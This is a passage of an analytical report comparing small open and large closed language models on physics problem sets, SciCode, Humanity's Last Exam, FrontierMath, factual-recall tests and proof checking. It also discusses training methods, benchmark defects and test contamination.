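Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the Easy and Medium problems and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the Hard ones, on topics from advanced undergraduate to postgraduate level. Language models then graded the problems, and the team kept only those with top marks on every criterion. GPT-5 also had to solve each problem independently, in one attempt for Easy and Medium problems and in at least one of three attempts for Hard ones. This left 2,829 of the 4,602 problems, and the team set aside 80 at each level for testing.

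The team also had Gemini 3 Pro convert human-written problems into the same format. This gave 480 problems from textbooks, exercise books and MIT courses, and 333 from teaching material in physics manuscripts on many subjects. GPT-5 didn't check these, because the team trusted the original solutions. A final test, TPBench, has 57 private, human-written problems in theoretical physics.

These checks can miss a mistake that Gemini and GPT-5 both make. They also missed some notes on conventions that revealed the method. Correcting those notes lowered one trained model's score on the Easy problems from about 60% to 54%.

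### The fall at the hardest level

The table gives average scores before any training on physics. The fourth column is the share of Hard problems that a model solved at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard, once in five | TPBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 81.5% | 85.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 89.0% | 88.8% | 30.2% | 57.5% | 63.7% |
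| gpt-oss-20b | 81.5% | 76.0% | 22.2% | 53.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 69.5% | 49.5% | 3.2% | 7.5% | 38.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39.4% | 26.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 25.7% |

On Easy problems, gpt-oss-20b tied with Claude Opus 4.5, but on Hard ones it solved only half as many. With five attempts it came within 9 points of Opus, which means that much of the gap came from solving the same kind of problem less reliably. This wasn't true of the two smallest models, which hardly ever solved a Hard problem. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 wrote about 16,900 tokens per Hard problem, twice as many as gpt-oss-20b, but the extra tokens helped little.

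Scores fall from Medium to Hard partly because each Hard problem combines two to five tasks, 2.8 on average, and the answer has to pass every test. If a model gets each task right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n tasks right with probability pⁿ. Using the Medium scores for p and 2.8 for n gives 64% for Claude Opus 4.5, 46% for gpt-oss-20b and 14% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. The gap between the first two doubles from 9 points to 18, even if the individual tasks are no harder. All three models actually score much lower than this, so the individual tasks must be harder too.

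Gemini may have an advantage on problems that other Gemini models wrote, and gpt-oss-20b on problems that another OpenAI model filtered. But small models' scores also fall sharply on TPBench, which has five levels of difficulty. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 solved 95.4% at the second level and 20.0% at the third, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 98.5% and 76.4%.

Woodward and colleagues argue that a problem's difficulty for these models depends more on the length of the derivation than on the physics knowledge required. Reference solutions average 2,677 characters for Easy problems and 4,638 for Hard ones. On Easy problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored higher on postgraduate topics (48.7%) than on advanced undergraduate topics (33.0%). One postgraduate problem gives a formula for the scattering of four gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and asks how it changes when a certain quantity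 is rescaled. The solver only has to count how often that quantity appears in the numerator and denominator.

The Easy and Medium problems were designed to include the necessary definitions, so they don't measure how much a lack of knowledge would lower the models' scores. The results are compatible with the small models' weakness on GPQA Diamond, where the questions don't supply the facts a model lacks.

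### Fine-tuning against reinforcement learning in physics

In the main training experiment, Woodward and colleagues trained one copy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 Easy problems, with 32 attempts per problem. They fine-tuned another copy on 3,761 correct traces that Qwen3-30B-A3B generated for the same problems.

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuned on traces | Reinforcement learning |
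| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 39.4% | 58.4% | 54.1% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 45.4% | 43.2% |
| Hard | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Textbooks and courses | 8.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |
| Physics manuscripts | 19.1% | 19.5% | 25.0% |
| TPBench | 25.7% | 29.0% | 31.4% |

Fine-tuning did slightly better on problems like those in training, and reinforcement learning did better on problems written by people, though the difference on TPBench is too small to be sure of. The gains carried over to other physics, but only reinforcement learning clearly improved scores on the manuscripts, and it did so in every field they covered. In general relativity, for instance, it raised the score from 26.3% to 33.2%, compared with 27.1% after fine-tuning.

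This doesn't show that fine-tuning transfers badly in general. Copies fine-tuned on Medium traces, or on all three levels, did better on the human-written problems than the copy in the table. Larger and more varied data may also help. In *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model and two others on up to 80,000 R1 traces for problems based on physics papers. They report improvements on three public benchmarks as well as their own.

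Gains from very narrow training did not transfer to other problems. When Woodward and colleagues used reinforcement learning on just 35 problems about fermions (the class of particles that includes electrons), the score on Easy fermion problems rose from 14.5% to 25.5%, but the score on other Easy problems stayed at about 39%.

Fine-tuning took 5 GPU hours, plus a share of the 144 hours spent generating traces with three teachers, while reinforcement learning took 640. A weaker teacher again gave the best results. Traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised the student's Easy score to 58.4%, compared with 47.3% for traces from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which solved more of the training problems and supplied more traces. The team suspects that the smaller teacher's traces were closer to the student's own in length and in how often they backtracked.

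With either method, the 7-billion-parameter model still scored lower on all six tests than Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a newer and smaller model with no extra physics training. At this scale, choosing a better starting model helped more than training on a thousand specialised problems. The team had difficulty improving the newer model with reinforcement learning.

### Which errors disappeared

To see what training had changed, the team had gpt-oss-120b classify the errors in wrong answers. Factual errors included misremembered physics, such as the wrong sign for the square of a standard matrix, as well as misreadings of the problem and self-contradictions. Mathematical errors included expanding (2x − 1)² as x² − 2x + 1. The other categories were faulty logic and faulty translation into code.

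Ten problems were among the 20 most improved under both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. On these, the untrained model gave 721 wrong answers in 1,000 attempts, compared with 240 after reinforcement learning and 214 after fine-tuning. Major factual errors per wrong answer fell from 0.55 to 0.28 after reinforcement learning and 0.32 after fine-tuning, while major mathematical errors rose from 0.50 to 0.64 and 0.60, respectively. Both kinds still became rarer overall because there were fewer wrong answers. Multiplying the rates by the number of wrong answers gives a fall in factual errors from about 400 to 70 under either method, and in mathematical errors from about 360 to about 150 after reinforcement learning and 130 after fine-tuning.

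The only feedback a model gets from reinforcement learning is whether its answer was right, so training can't directly supply a fact that the model never produces. It presumably made the model more consistent at recalling things it half knew and at reading the question properly. The error categories are also uncertain. In 52 of the same model's wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 10% of the errors as factual, while gpt-oss-120b labelled 17%. The team looked only at the most improved problems, so the results may not hold for those that training didn't help with.

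Fine-tuning reduced the model's self-correction, from an average of 24.2 backtracks per trace to 14.4. Reinforcement learning left the overall average about the same, but the model backtracked more in its correct attempts. That may be partly because it now solved harder problems, which need more checking.

### SciCode: chains of working code

SciCode tests whether a model can write working code for research problems in physics, chemistry, biology, materials science and mathematics. Its 65 test problems contain 283 sub-problems by one count and 288 by another. Each sub-problem requires a Python function that passes hidden tests, and a main problem counts as solved only if all its functions pass.

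One main problem is to calculate how much entanglement two receivers can obtain through noisy quantum channels. The first step is to write a function that represents a quantum state as a list of numbers. For a pair of two-level systems, both in their upper state, the function should return 0, 0, 0, 1. GPT-4o wrote a program that treated the pair as a single system and returned two numbers instead of four, an error that is enough to fail the whole problem.

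*No Test Cases, No Problem* (Raghavan and Mallick, 2026) compares open and closed models on SciCode. It lists one open model as DeepSeek R1 with 32 billion parameters. This must be the distilled Qwen model, since R1 itself is far larger.

| Model | Main problems (of 65) | Sub-problems (of 283) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 39 |
| Llama 4 | 2 | 41 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4 | 84 |
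| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 11 | 117 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 12 | 113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | 13 | 118 |

The closed models solved an average of 12 main problems, three times the distilled model's 4 and almost seven times the open models' average of 1.75. The paper incorrectly states that closed models solved nearly three times as many as open ones on average.

GPT-4o's result is the most surprising. The model did far worse than R1 on competition problems, yet it solved three times as many main problems in scientific programming as the model distilled from R1. Skill at competition mathematics evidently isn't enough to do well at scientific programming.

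### How errors add up over a chain

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 1.4 times as many sub-problems as the distilled model, but 3.25 times as many main problems. A main problem has 4.35 sub-problems on average, so if errors were independent, the ratio for main problems would be even larger, at about 4.4 (the sub-problem ratio to the power of 4.35). The table applies the same calculation to individual models. The last two rows use the corrected version of SciCode from *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which has about 4.5 sub-problems per main problem.

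| Model and version | Sub-problems solved | Main problems, if errors were independent | Main problems, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, original | 29.7% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, original | 41.7% | 2.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.2, corrected | 84.3% | 46% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, corrected | 98.3% | 93% | 92.2% |

Models usually solve more main problems than the formula predicts because their errors tend to cluster in the problems they misunderstand. Chaining sub-problems still widens the gaps between models. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 14 points on sub-problems and 22 on main problems, though the main-problem gap would be about 46 points if errors were independent.

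### Old models and a sensitive set-up

None of the closed models in the April study was close to the closed frontier when the study appeared. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the other two from spring 2025. They were even further behind by December 2026, when OpenAI had reached its GPT-6 series. The distilled model, from January 2025, was just as outdated.

All seven models also ran inside the paper's own system, MOSAIC, in which separate copies of a model plan, write and debug the code. The "distillation" in the paper's title means showing the model worked examples derived from solved problems, without any training. With GPT-4o, MOSAIC solved 12 main problems, compared with 7 for a plain set-up and 2 for one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The set-up can therefore matter as much as the gap between open and closed models. Raghavan and Mallick don't report how the distilled model did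 without MOSAIC.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has tested many models in a simpler set-up, giving each the relevant theory along with the problem. According to Berkeley Lab's *About SciCode*, the small open model gpt-oss-20b solved 6 of the 65 main problems (9.3%) at its high reasoning setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 5, gpt-oss-120b 7, Claude Sonnet 4 8 and GPT-5 11. gpt-oss-20b was competitive with two of the closed models from the April study, but solved only about half as many problems as GPT-5, released the same week. An updated version of R1 solved 4, so the distilled model's poor result may partly reflect its teacher's limits. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 17. These are mostly single runs, so differences of one or two problems mean little.

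### A faulty test

Even the best models scored low on SciCode, and Hu and colleagues found that errors in the test were much of the reason. They identified 192 defects, in 58 of 64 main problems, that could cause the test to reject correct answers. For example, some reference answers had the wrong sign, and some tests demanded more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic provides. After the team corrected the defects, the share of main problems solved by 12 models from 2026 rose from 9–27% to 69–92%.

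The defects also hid differences between models. The closed GPT-5.5 solved two more main problems than the open DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on the original test and eight more on the corrected one. The best open model on the corrected test, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved 84.4%, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2% but ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 81.2%. Hu and colleagues tested no small models, so the gap between small and large open models on the corrected version is unknown.

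On the original test, recent small models have come much closer to the frontier than R1's student did. According to Epoch AI, most published scores are now the share of sub-problems solved. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 44.7% for Qwen3.8 27B, close to the 45.8% of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model run at a medium reasoning setting. *SAIL* (2026) lists 39.9% to 44.3% for four open models with 35 billion parameters, and 51.2% for GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion. The highest scores in July 2026 were 60% for Claude Fable 5 and 59% for the large open model Kimi K3.

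Claude Fable 5 scores 15 points higher than Qwen3.8 27B and, taken at face value, large open models close nearly all of that gap. But defects affect 54% of SciCode's sub-problems, so scores near 60% may be close to the highest any model can get, which would shrink the differences between the top models' scores. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis no longer includes SciCode in its main index, which now tests science with newer benchmarks.

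Most of these tests also supply the scientific background, which Berkeley Lab does partly to give small models a better chance. When Hu and colleagues withheld it on the corrected version, the share of sub-problems solved fell by 10 to 17 points for three closed models and by 21 to 22 points for two large open models. Small models have probably learned less of this background than either group, so their scores could fall even further.

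## Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Unlike most SciCode runs, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath don't supply the scientific background with each problem, so a model has to rely on what it learned in training or, in some versions, on what it can look up. Closed models have improved quickly on both tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the model scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Small open models are far behind on Humanity's Last Exam, and nobody seems to have published a FrontierMath score for one.

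### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

When Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, "with tools", the model could search the web, open pages, run code and work through up to 3 million tokens. Hugo Bowne's page on the test lists 64.7% for this set-up and 56.8% for reasoning alone, so the table below puts scores with and without tools in separate columns.

The newest score for a small model without tools comes from Alibaba's model card, which AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.8 27B* reproduces. The card's row for Humanity's Last Exam has no note about tools, but its score of 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that none were used. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1% as an agent with tools, according to Wizwand's *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam 2,158 text-only*, one of several lists on a website that collects published scores.

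The scores for two older Qwen models are from LM Market Cap's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-UD-Q4_K_S.gguf* and Wizwand's *Complex Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE)*. Gemma 4's score is from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Tongyi-DeepResearch is listed in Wizwand's *Expert-Level Question Answering on Humanity's Last Exam*. Alibaba trained it to search the web, so it almost certainly used tools to get its score. The large open model's score is from its Hugging Face model card, *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*. R&D World (2026) collected the developers' figures for the closed models of June 2026.

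| Model | Parameters | Date | No tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Small open models* | | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 2025 | 8.9% | – |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 30B | By February 2026 | – | 32.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | April 2026 | 23% | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B | April 2026 | 21.4% | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27B | August 2026 | 30.8% | – |
| *Large open model* | | | | |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B | 2.4 trillion | 2026 | – | 57.9% |
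| *Closed models* | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | – | By June 2026 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | By June 2026 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | June 2026 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | September 2026 | – | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | By November 2026 | – | 67.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | November 2026 | – | 74.2% |

Mythos 5 is not generally available, but the public model Claude Fable 5 has the same parameters. According to R&D World, the two models score effectively the same except when a safety filter passes a question to Opus 4.8.

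On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Qwen3.8 27B answered about half as many questions correctly as Mythos 5, a gap of 28 points. On GPQA Diamond, Alibaba reports 89.2% for Qwen3.8 27B, which is 3.4 points, or about seven questions, below the 92.6% that OpenAI lists for Fable 5. Qwen3.8 27B has therefore nearly caught up with closed frontier models on GPQA Diamond, where DeepSeek's and Weibo's models did badly, but not on Humanity's Last Exam.

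The gap on Humanity's Last Exam has grown in percentage points but not in relative terms. In 2025, Qwen3-32B scored 8.9% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.4%, a gap of 9.5 points. That gap has since tripled, but in both years the small model answered about half as many questions correctly as the closed one. Small models improved from 8.9% to 30.8% without getting bigger.

In the 2025 comparison, almost all of the gap was between small and large open models. The updated R1 scored 17.7% and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 18.2%, both close to Gemini's score. Size doesn't fully explain the scores, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with extra training scored 9.0%, while the original R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 8.5%. But scores this low don't distinguish models well. If the multiple-choice questions, about a quarter of the total, had five options each, guessing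 on those alone would give around 5%.

Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, which avoids some of the differences between developers' set-ups. It measured 23% for Gemma 4 31B and 18% for GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis later measured 53% for Claude Fable 5, a record at the time, even though the model refused 9% of the questions. So by April 2026 a small open model had overtaken OpenAI's August 2025 model at its low reasoning setting, but it was 30 points below the record that a closed model set soon afterwards.

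When models can use tools, the gap between open and closed models depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison. The largest Qwen3.8 model scored 16.3 points below Claude Fable 5.2 but 0.7 points above GPT-6 Astra, which had just solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

AI Stats, another collection of published scores, lists 15.5% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters, and 14.9% for the larger gpt-oss-120b. It doesn't list whether the models had tools, so these scores can't go in either column.

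### FrontierMath's hardest tier

Tier 4 has 43 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that its scores normally cover the 41 that it keeps private. OpenAI's percentages correspond to the following numbers of solved problems:

| Closed model | Score | Problems solved, of 41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
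| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

Epoch AI lets every model run Python code but not search the web, so all its scores are with tools. A model can use up to a million tokens per problem and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. The June 2026 update corrected 12 problems in this tier and removed 7 others, so scores on the earlier version aren't comparable with scores on the updated one.

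OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the problems, but a very high score doesn't depend on that access, since Anthropic's models solved 36 problems without it. OpenAI's Astra leads by only four problems, and some of that lead could be luck.

OpenAI's comparison includes no open models. Nearly all FrontierMath problems are private, so the developer of a small model can't download the test and run it, as it can with AIME or Humanity's Last Exam. The closest substitute is the set of research-level mathematics tests that Dekoninck and colleagues ran in autumn 2026. The best open model of any size trailed GPT-6.1 Sol by 26 points on those tests, and a small model would probably trail by more.

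Many small models also can't hold a million tokens at once. The limit for Qwen3.8 27B is 256,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, so on a long problem it would have to discard or summarise some of its earlier work. Alibaba's newest small model can take in a million tokens, so this limit may not last.

### Why models that tie on AIME come apart

The small models Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Nano all scored below 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, although their AIME 2026 scores were close to that of GPT-5.2, a closed frontier model. On AIME 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 92.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 96.7%, a difference of about one problem. Gemma 4 31B scored 89.2%, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks*, and Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME '26 (Score)* lists 90.1% for Nemotron 3 Nano.

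This is partly because AIME is close to saturated, while the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had failed.

The tests also require very different amounts of knowledge. AIME problems draw on a small stock of school mathematics that every strong model has seen thousands of times. A question on Humanity's Last Exam may depend on several obscure facts, and a model that lacks any one of them can get it wrong. Suppose a small model knows 60% of such facts, a large one knows 85%, and a question requires three. If the chances of knowing each fact are independent, the small model knows all three 22% of the time (0.6³) and the large one 61% (0.85³). The 25-point gap on single facts grows to almost 40 points on sets of three, before any difference in reasoning is counted.

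FrontierMath has a similar effect within mathematics. A solver may need a theorem that only specialists in one branch know, and then has to complete a long calculation without a mistake. A small model can fail at either step.

Even closed models rank differently on the two tests. According to OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 9.8 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's Tier 4, but 7.8 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. A model that is exceptional at mathematics evidently doesn't always have the broadest knowledge, so neither test can substitute for the other.

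### Factual recall and model size

Tests of factual recall provide more direct evidence that small models know less. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* compares a 35-billion-parameter model to an open Alibaba model from July 2025, probably the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. The two scored similarly on practice AIME papers (84% for the small model and 87% for the older one) and on GPQA Diamond (82% and 80%). But on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the small model answered 20% correctly and the older one 40%.

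After seven months of progress, a much smaller model therefore matched the older one's reasoning but had only half its recall. An open Google model from April 2026, presumably from the Gemma 4 family, scored even lower, at 10%. The best score Epoch AI lists for any model is 94%.

Artificial Analysis found the same weakness with its own test, AA-Omniscience, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing when the model declines to answer. The scale runs from −100 to 100. Qwen3.5 27B had the same overall score as GPT-5 at medium effort on the firm's general index of ability, but scored far lower on AA-Omniscience:

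| Model | General index | AA-Omniscience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | −45 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | −42 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45 | −30 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 42 | −10 |

The small Qwen model scores 32 points below GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience. The larger open model from the same family, with almost 15 times as many parameters, scores 12 points higher than the small one but still 20 points below GPT-5. Size within the family therefore explains less than half of the difference in this case. GPT-5 may be larger still, though OpenAI doesn't disclose its size, but the training data or the training itself could also account for the rest.

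The score also depends on how willing a model is to guess. A model that knows 29% of the answers and guesses wrongly on all the other questions scores 29 − 71 = −42, the same as Qwen3.5 27B. If it declined to answer half of those other questions, it would score −6.5 and overtake GPT-5 without knowing anything more. Small models could improve here if they were trained to recognise when they don't know something. That wouldn't help on Humanity's Last Exam, where declining to answer earns nothing.

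Artificial Analysis concludes that small models can't close the gap in factual recall by reasoning for longer. That seems right for isolated facts, because a model can't deduce, say, a person's date of birth.

Science problems often mix recall and reasoning. Wang and colleagues' *FrontierScience* includes a chemistry olympiad problem about a chain of five compounds, each made from the one before. The problem doesn't name the first compound, but it gives the molar mass (96.08 grams per mole), describes part of the structure, and adds that dehydrating certain sugars produces the compound. A chemist may remember at once that this is furfural. A solver who doesn't remember can still work out the formula from the clues, but that takes longer and leaves more room for mistakes.

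Wizwand lists results for five Qwen3.5 models on an expert-level science test. They rise steadily with size:

| Qwen3.5 model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 4B | 34.7% |
| 9B | 42.4% |
| 35B | 54.3% |
| 122B | 59.8% |
| 397B | 70.5% |

Each doubling in size adds about 5 points on average, with no sign of the gains leveling off. But gpt-oss-120b scored only 34.4% on the same test, about the same as the smallest Qwen model, which has a thirtieth as many parameters. It seems that a model's size affects how much it can know and its training determines how much of that capacity it uses. These results fit the broad idea behind the compression-coverage hypothesis, that knowledge takes more parameters than reasoning does, but they don't establish how much knowledge a model of a given size could hold.

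A high score on a broad index can hide this weakness. In August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' general index, level with GPT-5.6 Luna and a point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "a truly astonishing model". It scores 20 on a later version of the index with harder tests. That version includes AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, a refined edition of Humanity's Last Exam, but the drop reflects all nine of its tests, several of which measure tool use.

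Alibaba's newest small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, has an unusual design that may bear on the problem. The company released the model's parameters on 4 December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Besides its 35 billion main parameters, the model has about 20 billion in "n-gram embeddings", according to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*. These embeddings form a table with an entry for each of many short sequences of tokens, and the model looks up the entries it needs instead of calculating with the whole table.

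Such a table could in principle store associations between names and facts while adding little computation. The table also brings the total to about 57 billion parameters, so it is debatable whether the model still counts as small. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that the model scores 25 on the new version of the index, 5 points more than Qwen3.8 27B. An overall score can't show whether better recall is the reason.

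### How far search tools help

If small models fail because they lack facts, letting them look facts up should help them more than it helps large models. Results for closed models are consistent with this. In R&D World's figures, tools added 10.8 points to GPT-5.5's score, 8.1 to Claude Opus 4.8's and 5.5 to Claude Mythos 5's. GPT-5.5, which gained the most, had the lowest score of the three without tools.

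However, a weaker model also has more errors to correct. Tools removed 18% of GPT-5.5's errors, 16% of Opus 4.8's and 13% of Mythos 5's, so the models differ much less by this measure. With tools, these models still failed most of the questions they had failed without them.

Small models built for searching gained more. Wizwand's February 2026 list has three with 30 billion parameters: Tongyi-DeepResearch at 32.9%, WebSailor-V2 at 30.6% and IterResearch at 28.8%. Qwen3-32B, an ordinary reasoning model of about the same size, scored 8.9% without tools. The comparison is imperfect because the search models were also specially trained to use search and may have answered a different selection of questions, but search and that training together appear to have more than tripled the score of a model this size.

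That put the best of them 2.3 points behind GPT-5 at high effort (35.2% on the list) and 8 points behind ByteDance's Seed-1.8, the top closed model (40.9%).

Large open models came closer. In Wizwand's March 2026 list, all the leading models ran as the same kind of agent, alternating between reasoning and using the same tools. ByteDance's newer Seed-2.0-Pro came first with 54.2%, and the best open model, GLM-5, was 3.8 points behind with 50.4%.

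As a rough estimate, Qwen3.8 27B's score would rise from 30.8% to between 40% and 44% if tools removed 13% to 18% of its errors, as they did for the closed models. If tools removed 26%, the reduction from Qwen3-32B to Tongyi-DeepResearch, the score would reach about 49%. Either way, the model would be at least 25 points below Claude Fable 5.2 and at least about 9 points below the largest Qwen3.8 model.

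There are several likely reasons. Humanity's Last Exam is meant to contain questions that a quick web search can't answer, so a model often has to find and combine several pieces of information. It also has to know enough about the subject to choose good search terms and recognise a relevant result. In the hummingbird question, for example, it has to find a description of the right small bone, not just any article about hummingbird anatomy. Some questions, especially in mathematics, require a derivation that isn't written down anywhere.

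Scores with tools are also less comparable than scores without them, because the questions are public and a search can turn up the answers. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam. It also had another model read all the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had apparently copied it. Other developers may be less strict, and a few dozen leaked answers among 2,500 questions would add a point or more to a score.

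### Checking proofs

If small models mainly lack stored knowledge, they should do better at checking proofs in competition mathematics, where nearly everything they need is in the problem and the proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs written by language models and graded by human experts. The closed models were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open ones were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 models with 35 and 122 billion parameters.

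The models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs that a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. A model that accepts every proof therefore scores 50%, however many of the proofs are correct. Qwen3.5-35B scored lowest, at 76.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its low reasoning setting, scored highest, at 87.7%. The small models were also more likely to change their verdict when asked about the same proof three times.

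Almost all of the gap came from the open models accepting flawed proofs more often than the closed ones, by 13.3 points on average. The two groups' rates of wrongly rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. In one case, gpt-oss-120b repeated a proof's invalid step with inequalities and approved it. In another, it supplied an argument missing from the proof and then accepted the proof as complete.

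The team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search for prompts that would prevent such mistakes. One of the best used the second habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. In 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of 12 prompts led gpt-oss-120b to find the error. Qwen3.5-35B flagged only 90 of the 140 with the same prompts, so the team's claim that small models already have most of the ability needed is less convincing for that model.

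These prompts were too strict to use alone, because some of them made models reject more than a third of correct proofs. The final method therefore has the model judge each proof 12 times, five times with a general prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts, and accepts the proof if at least eight verdicts are favourable.

An example shows why voting helps. Suppose a model accepts 85% of correct proofs and 40% of flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 72.5%. If its 12 verdicts were independent, at least eight would be favourable for 98% of correct proofs but only 6% of flawed ones, and balanced accuracy would rise to 96%. In practice, the verdicts are not independent, since a model that overlooks an error once is likely to overlook it again. On one of the three data sets, voting raised Qwen3.5-35B's consistency from 76.8% to 92.0% and its balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%,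 higher than that of either closed model. On another, Qwen3.5-35B with voting was about level with them.

The comparison favours the small models. They used 12 attempts per proof while the closed models used one, and Naik and colleagues report the voting method only for open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro might improve with voting too. Closed models also helped to develop the prompts, and the problems were all at olympiad level, where a checker doesn't need to know specialised theorems. Still, the result shows that a model that fits on one graphics card can do a useful part of a closed frontier model's work if the task supplies most of the information.

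### Writing proofs

In spring 2026, open models were much worse than closed models at writing proofs. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, GPT-5.4 scored 95% and the best open model tested, Step-3.5-Flash, scored 44.6%, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 96.7% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

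The 50-point gap here is more likely to come from training than from missing knowledge. Rewards for correct final answers do little to teach a model to write rigorous proofs. Olympiad problems require ingenuity and careful argument rather than obscure facts, and open models were already close to closed ones on contests that check only the final answer.

The small model MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B scored 123 out of 126 on proofs from a Chinese olympiad, which suggests that size isn't the obstacle either. Better proof checkers could help other small models reach similar results, because a checker that reliably rejects incomplete arguments can provide a reward for proofs, which an answer key can't.

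## Scores on problems that models could not have seen in training

Contest problems and their solutions spread across the web within days, so a model's score on an old contest can partly reflect memory. Comparing that score with its score on newly released problems gives an estimate of how much.

### How a student can meet a test in advance

Test problems can enter a distilled model's training in several ways. The base model's pre-training data may include the problem, often with a worked solution. The developer may also have put the problem, or a close variant, in the set of problems it gave the teacher to solve. If the teacher has memorised the answer, its trace can pass the filter for correct answers even when the reasoning is poor. A teacher that generates new training problems can also reproduce a memorised test problem without the developer noticing.

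Balunovic and colleagues point out that contamination can occur without training on the test. A developer who chooses among settings or versions of a model by their AIME scores is also fitting the model to AIME.

### Testing on new contests

MathArena, a platform built by Balunovic and colleagues, avoids most of these problems by testing models within hours or a few days of a contest. The team runs each model with the settings its developer recommends and flags any model that came out after the contest.

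To check AIME 2024 for contamination, the team compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests with those of human participants, since a lower score in 2025 could just mean that the problems were harder. A model that ranks with the top 5% of people one year should rank about the same the next. Many models did better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 rank would predict, often by 10% to 20%. QwQ-32B-Preview, which wrote the long traces in Li and colleagues' experiment, did about 40% better. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

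The table compares the AIME 2024 scores that DeepSeek and the Qwen Team published with the 2025 scores from MathArena.

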